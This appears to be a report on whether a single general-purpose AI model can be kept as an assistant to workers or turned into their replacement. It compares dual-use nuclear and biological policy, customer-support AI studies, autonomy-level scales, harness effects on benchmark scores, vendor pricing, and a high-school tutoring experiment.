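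Such effects can occur without anyone intending them. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought the inventors had intended these results.

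He also cites the historian David Noble's work on two ways of automating a machine tool. With record/playback, the machine records the movements as a machinist makes a part, then repeats them. With numerical control, the machine follows a written program, which usually comes from an office rather than the shop floor. Much like the two claims offices, the two systems have similar components but give workers and managers different amounts of power.

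Winner thought other technologies were less flexible. The atom bomb *requires* a rigid chain of command in any country, because the alternative is too dangerous. Advocates of solar energy claim only that it is *strongly compatible* with democracy, because communities can understand and run small installations themselves. Winner doubted even this, and expected the effects of renewable energy to depend on the specific equipment and institutions people built.

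A general-purpose model doesn't require displacement, since a clerk can decide claims with its help. It is harder to say whether the model is strongly compatible with displacement. A firm can run as many copies as it is willing to pay for, at any hour, which makes replacing people attractive. But the low cost of running a model also helps someone who could never afford a lawyer. Producing models has a more one-sided effect than using them. Developing a leading model takes enormous data centres and a great deal of capital, which favours a few large firms even when the people who use the model gain agency from it.

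If the model is a flexible technology, people can still influence how it affects them by choosing how to build it into products and workplaces. Winner thinks they have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit fix their choices. Software is a partial exception, because an insurer can change its claims software in an afternoon, while New York couldn't easily raise two hundred bridges. Bad arrangements are therefore easier to undo, though good ones are also harder to keep. Staffing is less reversible. If an insurer stops training clerks, after ten years it may have nobody who could take the decisions back.

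### Tools that people have to use

The social critic Illich (1973), in *Tools for Conviviality*, thought that scientific discoveries could serve two opposite purposes, turning people into accessories of machines and bureaucracies or enlarging what each person can do and control. He called tools that serve the second purpose "convivial". Anyone can easily use a convivial tool, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. Using it requires no certificate and doesn't prevent others from using it, and nobody is obliged to use it.

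The distinction has little to do with how advanced a tool is. Illich counted the telephone as convivial, because callers decide whom to call and what to say. He was less impressed by the jet airliner, whose pilot had become an operator acting on data processed by a computer. He thought the pilot was still in the cockpit only because no better computer existed or because the unions insisted.

A chatbot meets most of these conditions, since its users need no licence and choose their own purposes. But the firm that trains a chatbot influences every answer, whereas a telephone company has no say in what callers tell each other. Whether people are obliged to use a chatbot also depends on what others do. If most job applicants write their applications with AI, employers may start asking for much longer ones, and anyone who prefers to write their own will have to adopt the tool or fall behind. Illich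 had seen something similar with cars, since people without one couldn't get to the airport and so couldn't fly either.

The chatbot might therefore stop being convivial without any change to its software. Illich thought some tools, such as networks of multilane highways, were destructive no matter who owned them. But he meant his criteria as guidelines for the balance among all the tools a society uses, not as a test to apply mechanically to one tool at a time, and a convivial society could keep some schools, fast trains and even television. This makes his criteria hard to apply before a product is released, because an inspector can't see how many people will adopt it. The inspector can still ask whether someone who refuses the product will have another way to do the same thing.

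### What a designer can settle in advance

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes answer Pitt in the same volume. They distinguish the value that designers *intend*, the value that the artifact *embodies*, and the value that people *realise* when they use it. An artifact embodies a value if someone designed it to serve that value and, as a result, it can do so in suitable circumstances. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers design it to protect the people behind it. A speed bump still embodies traffic safety if someone puts it on a racetrack to make the race more exciting, but the drivers there don't realise that value.

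An ordinary knife, by contrast, is designed for cutting and not for health, even though cutting bread may help keep someone healthy. Likewise, a hygrometer is for measuring humidity, not protecting paintings, though a museum can use its measurements to protect them.

By this standard, a general-purpose model is more like a hygrometer than a dike. Van de Poel and Kroes suggest identifying the value an artifact embodies by looking at the value people realise when they use it properly, roughly as its designers planned. They admit that proper use may not settle the result. It mostly does for a dike, because a dike has only one use. But helping a customer appeal against a refusal and refusing the claim automatically could both be proper uses of the insurer's model, and the developer may sell it for both. The more uses a design allows, the less it can determine which value people will realise.

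Van de Poel and Kroes add that a "museum hygrometer", if one existed, might embody the value of protecting paintings. Similarly, a claims assistant that sets out the evidence and leaves the decision to a clerk could embody support for the clerk's judgement, even though the model inside it doesn't. But this value comes from the parts of the product that narrow its use, and a buyer can change those parts more easily than the model.

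One objection to comparing AI with hygrometers is that the models behind artificial agents can contain representations of moral values. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) makes this argument, and points out that the debate has mostly concerned technologies without AI. For example, a developer might train a model to be honest, and it might stay fairly honest whether it was writing letters or assessing claims. Its generality would then not prevent it from embodying that value.

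This is a good objection, but it applies better to honesty, which mostly concerns what the model writes, than to agency. Whether the model displaces people depends on how its output is used. When the insurer's model recommends refusing a claim, the file doesn't show whether a clerk will read the recommendation or a payment system will carry it out. The insurer could supply that information, but it could also get it wrong or lie.

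### Materials, facilities, users and intent

People who try to control dangerous biology and nuclear technology don't need to settle any of this. They look for something they can count, inspect, license or prohibit.

Regulators of nuclear power and biology can start by controlling dangerous materials. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of plutonium and enriched uranium, and American laboratories must register before they work with the most dangerous pathogens. AI also depends on a scarce material, the advanced chips that developers use to train and run models. But the same chips are used for AI that assists a clerk and AI that replaces one, so rationing chips would slow both kinds of AI without separating them.

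Nuclear inspectors visit enrichment plants, although Iran and North Korea both managed to build some in secret. A very large data centre would be harder to hide. Inspectors there could tell that a company was training a model, but not whether its customers would use the model to support their staff or replace them, because displacement happens in the customers' own offices, schools and hospitals.

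Controls on users work when dangerous users differ from ordinary ones. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer works at a real laboratory, and American authorities vet the people who handle listed pathogens. But a company that replaces its claims clerks with an AI model is an ordinary customer with a lawful business, and its legal department may use the same model to help its lawyers think.

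The remaining way to separate the two kinds of AI is by intent, as the Biological Weapons Convention does for biology. The convention prohibits agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may grow a pathogen for a vaccine but not for a weapon. But an insurer that automates claims also has a peaceful justification, because it wants to pay its customers faster and spend less. Nobody in the company needs to want clerks, or people in general, to lose influence.

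The harm may also come from many choices that are each harmless on their own. Suppose 1,000 people can each hand some of their business to an AI agent and gain 10 by doing so. Suppose too that each time someone does this, institutions depend slightly less on human participation, which leaves each of the 1,000 people worse off by 0.02. Someone who does it alone comes out 9.98 ahead, but if everyone does it, each person gains 10 and loses 20. The numbers are invented, and if the loss were 0.005 instead of 0.02, everyone would end up 5 ahead. In either case, stopping one person achieves almost nothing, whereas stopping one person from releasing a pandemic virus could save millions of lives.

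The choice can also be good for the person who makes it. A pensioner who has spent months disputing a bill with his energy supplier might hand the dispute to an AI agent, which wins it. He then has more agency than before. If most customers do the same, the supplier may have its own AI answer them and close its telephone line, leaving customers who want to speak to a person worse off. No one has broken a law, and a rule against using such agents, meant to protect people's agency, would have disempowered the pensioner.

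### Reactors and bombs

Nuclear technology looks like the more hopeful comparison, because reactors and bombs rely on much of the same knowledge but are still easy to tell apart. Uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, 3 to 5 per cent of the uranium in most power station fuel, and typically about 90 per cent of the uranium in a weapon. Inspectors can measure this percentage. Reactor fuel can melt and spread radioactivity, but it can't explode like a bomb.

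The technologies for making reactor fuel and weapons material cannot be advanced independently, though. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes more than 200 kilograms of natural uranium, but only about 27 kilograms of uranium already enriched to 4 per cent, because most of the unwanted material has been removed. A plant that makes 4 per cent fuel has done about three-quarters of the separation work needed for a weapon. In terms of the three tests, nuclear policy copes with this enormous spillover because the products are identifiable and turning one into the other takes equipment and time, during which inspectors may notice.

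Even so, the separation is imperfect. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Winner worried that if power stations ran on recycled plutonium, governments might use the risk of theft to justify background checks, wiretapping and covert surveillance. Peaceful nuclear power could then take on some of the bomb's authoritarian organisation.

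For AI, the best candidate for the distinguishable artifact is the whole system as the insurer runs it, including the rules about who may approve a payment. The model itself doesn't qualify, because it is the same in both claims offices. An inspector would have to check the clerk's workload as well as whether payments wait for the clerk's approval. A clerk who must approve 400 claims in eight hours has 72 seconds for each, and will probably accept nearly everything the model recommends.

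So inspectors have to examine the workplace as well as the software, and they can do that only after the insurer has set it up. This setup is also easier to convert than a stock of reactor fuel, since the insurer might need only to change a setting and raise the clerk's quota. Other obstacles could slow the conversion, such as a regulator that wants a named person to answer for each refusal, and inspectors would get more warning from these than from anything in the software.

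### Rules without a clean line

A defender of the comparison can reply that dual-use policy is less tidy than critics suggest. Uranium enrichment is continuous, and the official 20 per cent boundary between low and high enrichment is a convention. Biologists handle the same microbe under different precautions depending on the experiment. American rules require researchers to register only if they hold more than a tiny amount of botulinum toxin. Regulators in both fields often base their rules on degree and setting, without having found two separate technologies.

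They also change defaults. Many research reactors once ran on highly enriched uranium. Since 1978, an American-led programme has helped convert dozens of them to low-enriched fuel, without anyone having to decide whether a particular reactor was really peaceful. The conversions let scientists continue their research with less bomb material in circulation.

Rules for AI could work similarly. They could require human review of refusals but not of approvals, or be stricter about welfare benefits than about film recommendations. European data protection law already has a rule of this kind, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions. A private citizen's consent can't authorise a neighbour to keep plutonium, but people's willingness to use an AI system is a good reason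 to allow it, even though willing use is also one of the ways people could collectively lose influence.

The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks policy needs a clean line, but it doesn't provide the agreed scale that makes nuclear rules workable. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment to a fraction of a per cent, and nearly everyone agrees that higher enrichment is more dangerous. We have no comparable measure of how much a claims system displaces people, and economists who agree on the facts about London's taxis still disagree about whether the change was good for workers.

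In one respect, though, the task is easier with AI. A single escaped pathogen can start a pandemic, so controls on the most dangerous pathogens have to work almost every time. If replacing people with AI does harm through the combined effect of many choices, a rule that only half of all insurers obeyed could still preserve a good deal of human influence, as long as the insurers that ignored it didn't drive the others out of business.

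## What separates an assistant from a replacement when both run on the same model?

An assistant and a replacement can be identical in some parts of the product and opposite in others. The developer controls how the model is trained, a software vendor usually builds the harness and the screens, and the firm that buys the product decides what its staff will do. A rule that requires human review has to apply to a part that one of them controls.

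Customer support is a good place to compare assistants and replacements because companies already sell both. In an assistant, the model reads a customer's messages and suggests a reply to a support worker, who can send, edit or ignore it. In a replacement, the model answers the customer itself. The industry calls support workers "agents", but here the word always means software that carries out tasks, as AI companies now use it.

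The table goes through the layers for this example. The costs are rough judgements.

| Layer | What the two versions share | What differs | Who decides | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad training | Everything | Nothing | The model's developer | Months, and many millions of dollars |
| Post-training | Knowledge of the product, accuracy, tone | Whether the model tends to ask or to carry on alone | The developer, sometimes the vendor | Days for a light adjustment, months for a deep one |
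| Harness | Access to the chat and the help pages | How much the model remembers, and whether it runs without a person | The vendor | Days or weeks of engineering |
| Interface and defaults | The text of the reply | Who sees the reply first | The vendor, then the firm | Often minutes |
| Permissions | Reading the customer's account | Paying refunds, cancelling orders, closing cases | The firm | Minutes, plus any internal approval |
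| Division of work | The customers' problems | How many people the firm employs, and what they decide | The firm's managers | Little to cut a team, much more to rebuild it |

### Suggestions for five thousand support workers

In the autumn of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, a large American business software company began giving its support staff suggestions from an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) analysed 3 million chats by 5,172 of the company's support workers, most of them in the Philippines. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, mostly spent finding out what was wrong.

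Comparing workers with and without the tool would have overstated its effect. Workers who had it resolved 2.5 chats an hour and those who never got it resolved 1.7, but the first group had been faster to begin with. Fortunately for the researchers, the vendor could train only a few people at a time, so members of the same team got the tool in different months. That let them estimate an equation of this form:

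chats resolved per hour = worker's usual level + effect of the month + effect of experience + β × (1 with the tool, 0 without)

"Generative AI at Work" reports that customer-support workers resolved 0.30 more chats an hour after they got an AI assistant, a 15 per cent increase from 1.97. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30 per cent. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little. Customers were about as satisfied as before.

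The vendor had trained GPT-3 further on past chats, labelled by how quickly and successfully they ended, with extra weight on chats by the best workers. This taught the model what an excellent support worker would write next, which a model also needs to know to answer customers directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the tool was meant to augment workers. Only the worker saw its suggestions, and the worker was free to ignore them. Both are features of the interface, and the vendor could have removed them by sending the top suggestion straight to the customer.

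In 2020 the results would probably have been bad. Models of that generation made things up unpredictably, and the tool offered no suggestion when it had too few examples of a problem. The tool may therefore have been an assistant partly because its model wasn't good enough to replace workers. The study can't show what the company would have chosen with a better model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms might respond to the gains by hiring more novices, or by looking for more powerful systems that replace labour altogether. They had no data on wages or on the company's overall demand for labour.

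A support company is also unlikely to pay for broad training that produces only an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates of about $5 million for training GPT-3 and $65 million for the computing for its successor, GPT-4. Vendors instead rent a general-purpose model and create the difference between an assistant and a replacement in what they build on top of it.

The Chinese company Alibaba has since tested an assistant in its own customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that support workers replied faster and took a larger part in the conversation, even in its later stages, when the assistant was no longer active. Customers had to upload fewer pictures to explain their problems. The experiment found little sign that workers had become faster by passing on the assistant's text without thinking, so people can use an assistant without merely relaying what it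 writes.

### Five levels of autonomy

A product's *autonomy level* is how much it does before a person must decide, approve or intervene. Engineers have rated autonomy on scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of AI agents inside companies, traces these scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. ARC itself adopts a newer five-level scale.

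That scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's remaining role. At the first level, the user is an *operator*. A support worker, for example, runs the conversation, and the software suggests replies but does nothing until the worker agrees. At the second, the worker is a *collaborator* who might talk to the customer while the software searches the billing records, and who can take over the software's part at any time. At the third, the software leads and the worker is a *consultant*, who answers its questions and can ask for changes but may be unable to edit the reply directly. At the fourth, the worker is an *approver*, whom the software contacts only when it gets stuck or needs permission for something consequential, such as a large refund. At the fifth, the worker is an *observer* who can read the logs and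 press an emergency stop.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose among these levels without changing the model. They imagine an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level and is always asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the first level the user plans the research and asks for summaries along the way, while at the fifth the agent delivers a finished report. These are sketches, not experiments, but they are convincing on this limited point, since a developer can clearly make a capable agent stop and ask the user.

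Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy as AI systems become more capable and general, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The two views are compatible, because capability limits how much autonomy a firm can give a system and still get acceptable work, but the firm can choose any level below that limit. When GPT-3 was the best model available, a support company had few levels to choose from. As models improve, the firm can still keep its staff in charge, but it gives up more money by doing so.

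Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to issue *autonomy certificates* stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would need a new certificate after changing the tools or the setting, because a support agent that gains the ability to edit a customer database, for example, may behave differently. This proposal comes close to meeting the first test of separability, since an inspector could certify a product before its release.

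However, the proposed test for awarding levels doesn't distinguish an agent designed to work under supervision from one that needs supervision because it makes mistakes. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help and rates it at the fifth level if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. An agent that never asks for help but makes so many mistakes that a person has to rescue it would therefore get a low rating. The test measures how much help an agent needs, and a later version of the same product might need none.

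A high level of autonomy also doesn't imply broad permissions. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from the range of things software can do, which they call "agency", a word this report uses for people. A program that answers 10,000 questions about opening hours overnight has a lot of autonomy and hardly any permissions. A program that can pay refunds, but only after a worker confirms each one, has more permissions and less autonomy. The first program has still taken over somebody's work, so a firm that restricts only what its software is allowed to do won't necessarily keep people involved.

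### Helping with a task or taking it over

The economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika say in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) that AI automates some tasks and collaborates on others, but can't do both at the same time in the same task. Whether it automates or collaborates depends on its design and on how someone uses it.

Their clearest example compares two cockpit technologies, the autopilot and the heads-up display. An autopilot flies the aircraft and leaves the pilot with little to do. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot switched itself off as designed. The startled crew, who had little recent practice in flying by hand, faced at least 19 warning messages and lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. A heads-up display projects information from the flight computer onto a transparent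 screen in front of the pilot, who keeps flying. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot is already at the controls. Airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots landed with these displays than when the aircraft landed itself.

An autopilot and a heads-up display rely on much the same flight data but use it differently. A support company can likewise use the same model in either way. If the model answers customers until it gets stuck, then passes an angry customer to a worker who has to read 30 messages, it works something like the autopilot. It is closer to the heads-up display if the worker runs the chat while the model shows the customer's history and the likely causes of the problem.

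Autor and Manyika also claim that a tool designed to automate a task makes a poor collaborator if it can't fully automate it. They cite an experiment with radiologists who used CheXpert, an AI tool for reading chest scans. The tool was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. They often overruled predictions that were confident and correct, and deferred to uncertain ones. The tool couldn't explain its predictions or discuss a case, so a radiologist who disagreed could only choose between its answer and their own.

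The support study fits this claim only in part. GPT-3 helped novices a great deal, even though it had learned to write what the best workers would write, which sounds like training for automation. It did little for experts, whose chats got slightly worse. Autor and Manyika warn of the opposite pattern in fields such as law, where they think AI tools can make experts more productive but mislead novices. The results may differ from CheXpert's partly because support workers can edit part of a suggested reply, which radiologists can't do with a probability. If so, whether a model makes a good collaborator depends at least as much on the interface as on the aim of its training.

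The claim that a tool can't both automate a task and collaborate on it also depends on where the task begins and ends. If answering a customer is one task, the support tool collaborated on it. If drafting and checking are separate tasks, the tool automated the drafting and left the checking to the worker. Anyone can therefore explain away a counterexample by dividing the work into smaller tasks. The claim is still useful to an inspector who has already settled what counts as the task, because the inspector can usually tell who decides what the customer is told.

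Autor and Manyika recommend collaboration where full automation isn't yet possible, but they don't think it is always better than automation, which suits a lift, for example. In 2025 they expected a great deal of expert work to remain beyond full automation for most of the next decade. Their argument for collaboration therefore weakens for any task where AI improves faster than they expected. Someone who cares about people's agency would need another reason to keep a person involved once AI can do the task alone.

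### What workers wanted and what experts thought possible

The *Human Agency Scale*, from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), starts from the person, whereas most scales of autonomy start from the machine. At H1, an AI agent handles a task entirely by itself, and at H2 it needs a little human input. At H3, the person and the agent are equal partners who do better together than either would alone. At H4, the agent needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement. *Future of Work with AI Agents* treats H1 and H2 as suited to automation and H3 to H5 as suited to augmentation.

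Between January and May 2025, "Future of Work with AI Agents" surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about computer tasks from their own jobs, and asked 52 AI experts what was feasible for the same 844 tasks. After considering how much they enjoyed each task and whether they might lose their jobs, workers on balance favoured automating 46 per cent of the tasks. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17 per cent of tasks.

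Asked how much human involvement they wanted, workers most often chose equal partnership, which was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts chose the same level for only 27 per cent of tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5 per cent of tasks, and less for about a quarter. The experts judged that AI agents could already do most tasks alone in 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents.

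Workers' doubts about AI's quality probably explain some of the gap between their ratings and the experts'. Shao and colleagues describe the workers' ratings as how much involvement they wanted, but workers were asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. A proofreader who answered "considerable" might have wanted to stay involved, or might have doubted that AI could proofread. Among workers who expressed worries about AI, distrust of its accuracy was about twice as common as fear of losing their jobs. If workers' doubts fade as they see better systems, their answers could move towards the experts' without any change in what they value.

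H3's definition has a similar problem. It requires that the person and the model do better together than either would alone, which can stop being true when the model improves, even if the person is as capable as before. By contrast, at Feng and colleagues' second level, a firm can keep the worker as a collaborator however good the software becomes. So the Human Agency Scale shows where people are useful at a given time, and a funder who wants to keep them in charge can't rely on it for long. The experts' ratings, from early 2025, are already old.

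Workers don't usually decide whether AI assists or replaces them. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator with the tasks in their survey. About 41 per cent of the matches were with tasks that workers had little wish to automate, and the start-ups were spread fairly evenly regardless of what workers wanted automated. Inside a firm, managers divide the work, and in customer support they can give more of it to AI without dismissing anyone, because industry estimates suggest that 60 per cent of support workers leave every year. At that rate, a centre with 100 workers that stopped replacing leavers would have 40 after a year and 16 after two. Rebuilding the workforce would be slow and expensive, since losing and replacing one worker in the United States costs $10,000 to $20,000, and new staff take months to become good at the job.

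### One model, two harnesses

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, suggest that an AI product's abilities depend on its harness as well as its model. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains between steps. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves and discards the rest of its reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses this harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories so the models can keep using them.

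The difference in reasoning between the headline runs doesn't explain the gap in their scores. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. The better run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

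OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the benchmark's public games with the official harness. That harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra make its explanation more credible.

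The size of the effect may be quite different in customer support than in puzzle games. Still, these results count against judging a product by its model alone. An inspector might test Astra with the standard harness and conclude that it is too forgetful to work unsupervised, but that conclusion could be wrong for the same model with another harness.

Better memory helps an assistant, but it probably helps a replacement more. Suppose a customer has been disputing a charge for three weeks. If an assistant has no record of the case, a support worker who has handled it from the start can supply the history. A model working alone has nobody to do this, so without that record it has to start again. Improvements to the harness would then raise the value of both versions by different amounts, which is a reason to think that spillover between them is incomplete in this layer.

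### Where the weights differ

An assistant and a replacement can differ in their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because developers choose which behaviour to reward. In one kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. If the tasks are long and nobody is available to help, the model learns to work on its own.

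Suppose a model in training is handling a simulated customer who wants a refund, and it can't tell which of two policies applies. A guess is right 60 per cent of the time and a correct outcome earns 1 point, so guessing earns 0.6 points on average. The simulation has no supervisor, so an attempt that stops to ask one earns nothing, and training favours guessing. If the simulation instead includes a supervisor who always gives the right answer, and deducts 0.2 points for the interruption, asking earns 0.8 points and the same training method teaches the same model to ask.

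Feng and colleagues suggest that research across the field concentrates on automation partly because the usual benchmarks score only whether an agent completes a task by itself, though they don't measure how strong this influence is. A vendor can partly override a model's habits by writing an instruction such as "ask before issuing any refund" into the software. But a model that has learned to recognise when it should ask will probably be a better assistant than one that follows such a rule. Whether developers can go further and train a model to empower people is a separate question.

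Training also fits a model to its harness. OpenAI says it trains its models with their private reasoning retained and with summaries of long conversations, exactly as it deploys them in its own products. The weights and the harness are therefore not fully independent. A vendor can still use such a model to show suggestions to a support worker, but the model's developer prepared it for long stretches of work.

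The same improvement can make a model both a better assistant and a better replacement. When OpenAI released Astra, it claimed substantial improvements in understanding what users intend, and presented them to users as a reason to delegate tasks with greater confidence. Understanding intentions better also makes a model a better assistant.

### What the companies promise

Several companies present their AI as being on people's side, but they attribute this to different layers of the technology. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, who he said wanted to direct AI centrally towards automating all valuable work. His distinction is about who directs the AI, which depends on the interface and permissions, so the same model could be used either way. Meta has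 products on both sides of this distinction, a chat assistant that works for whoever opens it and an AI agent that answers customers for businesses.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in November 2025 of a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people within set limits, often in one field such as medicine, and without a high degree of autonomy. His promise concerns how much autonomy the models have and, if they really are specialised, how they are trained. Feng and colleagues use Microsoft Copilot to illustrate their lowest level of autonomy. But Microsoft also sells Copilot Studio, which firms can use to build agents that deal with customers directly.

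Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, said at its 2025 launch that it wanted to build systems that work with people, not only fully autonomous ones. Its first product, Tinker, is a service for fine-tuning open models. The customer supplies the data and decides what to reward, so a support company could use it to train a model that asks its staff good questions or one that never consults them. Tinker gives customers more control over the weights, but it does not affect whether they empower anyone else.

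Two smaller companies have aims that would be harder to reverse with a setting. One, humans&, wants to train models to understand people over time and help groups work together, which would put the difference between an assistant and a replacement into the model's weights. The other, Workshop Labs, wants each person to have a model that learns from their own work and stays under their control. Brynjolfsson argues that workers lose bargaining power once a company has put their knowledge into software. In the support study, a tool trained on the best workers' chats could do some of what made those workers valuable. If they had controlled the model, they might have been able to charge for it.

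Such statements are easy to make, and a company can believe its own statements and still sell whatever its business customers want. Prices are better evidence because they determine which version earns the vendor more.

### Paying per person or per job

Intercom, a company that makes customer-service software, sells both an assistant and a replacement on the same price list. Copilot, which helps support workers in their inbox, costs $29 a month for each worker on an annual plan, or $35 when paid monthly. Fin, which answers customers itself, costs $0.99 per "outcome". Every plan includes access to Fin, while unlimited use of Copilot is an optional extra. *Intercom Pricing 2026 (Now Fin)* (Timms, 2026) reports that the company renamed itself Fin in May 2026.

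Its competitor Zendesk has a similar arrangement. *Zendesk Support pricing explained in 2026* (Indriawan) lists its assistant, also called Copilot, at $50 a month per worker. Abbas (2026) reports that Zendesk charges $1.50 for each request its AI resolves if the customer commits to a volume in advance, and $2.00 otherwise. Those rates come from other software vendors' guides. Coworker, another such guide, notes that Zendesk's own page explains how it bills resolutions but doesn't state the rate. Coworker also quotes Zendesk as saying that AI agents come with the customer's plan, while Copilot is an add-on. Both companies therefore include the replacement in their standard packages and charge extra for the assistant.

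A vendor that charges per job has to define a completed job. Intercom counts an outcome if the customer confirms that the problem is solved or doesn't ask for more help, so a customer who gives up could count as a success. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a stricter rule at Fin's launch in 2023, when Intercom charged only if the customer confirmed the solution. Zendesk waits 72 hours after the customer's last message, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the AI resolved the request. If the model judges that it didn't, the conversation doesn't count against the client firm's allowance.

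Firms that use Zendesk can also choose whether to pay automatically for more resolutions or pause the AI agent when their allowance runs out. Staff handle the customers while the agent is paused, so one billing setting can change how much work people do.

The support study allows a rough comparison of these prices, although its chats were from 2020 and 2021 and were harder than most. A worker with the tool resolved about 2.27 chats an hour, or 318 in a month of 140 hours. Intercom would earn $29 for helping that worker, but $315 if Fin resolved the same chats, almost 11 times as much. The firm would pay about $2.25 for Fin to resolve an hour's worth of chats, which is far below an American hourly wage. Copilot can also be worth its price, because a worker who resolves 0.30 more chats an hour resolves 42 more a month, at 69 cents each. But Intercom can sell Copilot only for as many people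 as the firm employs.

Charging per worker gives a vendor some reason to want its customers to keep their staff. Timms lists Intercom's middle plan at $85 a month for each worker, or $114 with Copilot. If a firm paying the Copilot price cut its support team from 100 people to 50, Intercom would lose $5,700 a month. It would earn that back if Fin resolved about 5,760 more chats a month, the monthly work of 18 of the 50 people who left.

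## Do the defaults of the same model change what happens to its users?

Intercom earns more when Fin answers a customer than when Copilot helps a support worker do it, but we can't tell from prices how either product affects its users. Researchers can find out by giving the same model to several groups under different settings, then testing everyone without it. Most experiments of this kind concern learning, which is only part of agency. People can give up some skills without losing any control over their lives. But someone who can't judge a model's work has little choice except to accept it, so what people learn while using a model affects how much they can decide later.

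### One model, two tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 at a high school in Turkey. In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes practised maths in one of three groups. One used textbooks and notes as usual. Another had *GPT Base*, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had *GPT Tutor*, which looked the same but had hidden instructions to give hints and hold back the answer.

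The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades.

During practice, students without AI scored 28 per cent on average. Students using GPT Base, the plain chat version, scored about 14 points higher (a relative gain of 48 per cent), and those using GPT Tutor scored about 36 points higher (127 per cent). In the exam, students without AI scored 32 per cent on average. The GPT Base group scored about 5 points lower (a relative drop of 17 per cent), and the GPT Tutor group scored almost exactly the same as students without AI.

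A different set of instructions removed nearly all the harm, although students learned no more with the better version than with a textbook. Those with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Students who misjudge their own learning like this are unlikely to pick the setting that serves them best.

But the two chatbots differed in more than whether they gave answers. GPT Tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had neither, and it gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time. Its users may have done badly in the exam because wrong answers misled them, or because any answer saved them from thinking. Bastani and colleagues checked whether the damage was greatest on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base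 most often got wrong. They found no such pattern for errors of logic, by far the most common kind, and only a weak one for arithmetic errors. The students' most frequent message was "What is the answer?", which also suggests that copying was the main problem. A third chatbot that had the solutions and gave them out freely would have shown which explanation was right.

### Newer models and study modes

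GPT-4 is now old, and a current model would seldom get a high-school problem wrong. Plain chat would therefore mislead students less, but they would also have more reason to copy its answers, so it's hard to guess from the Turkish result what would happen today.

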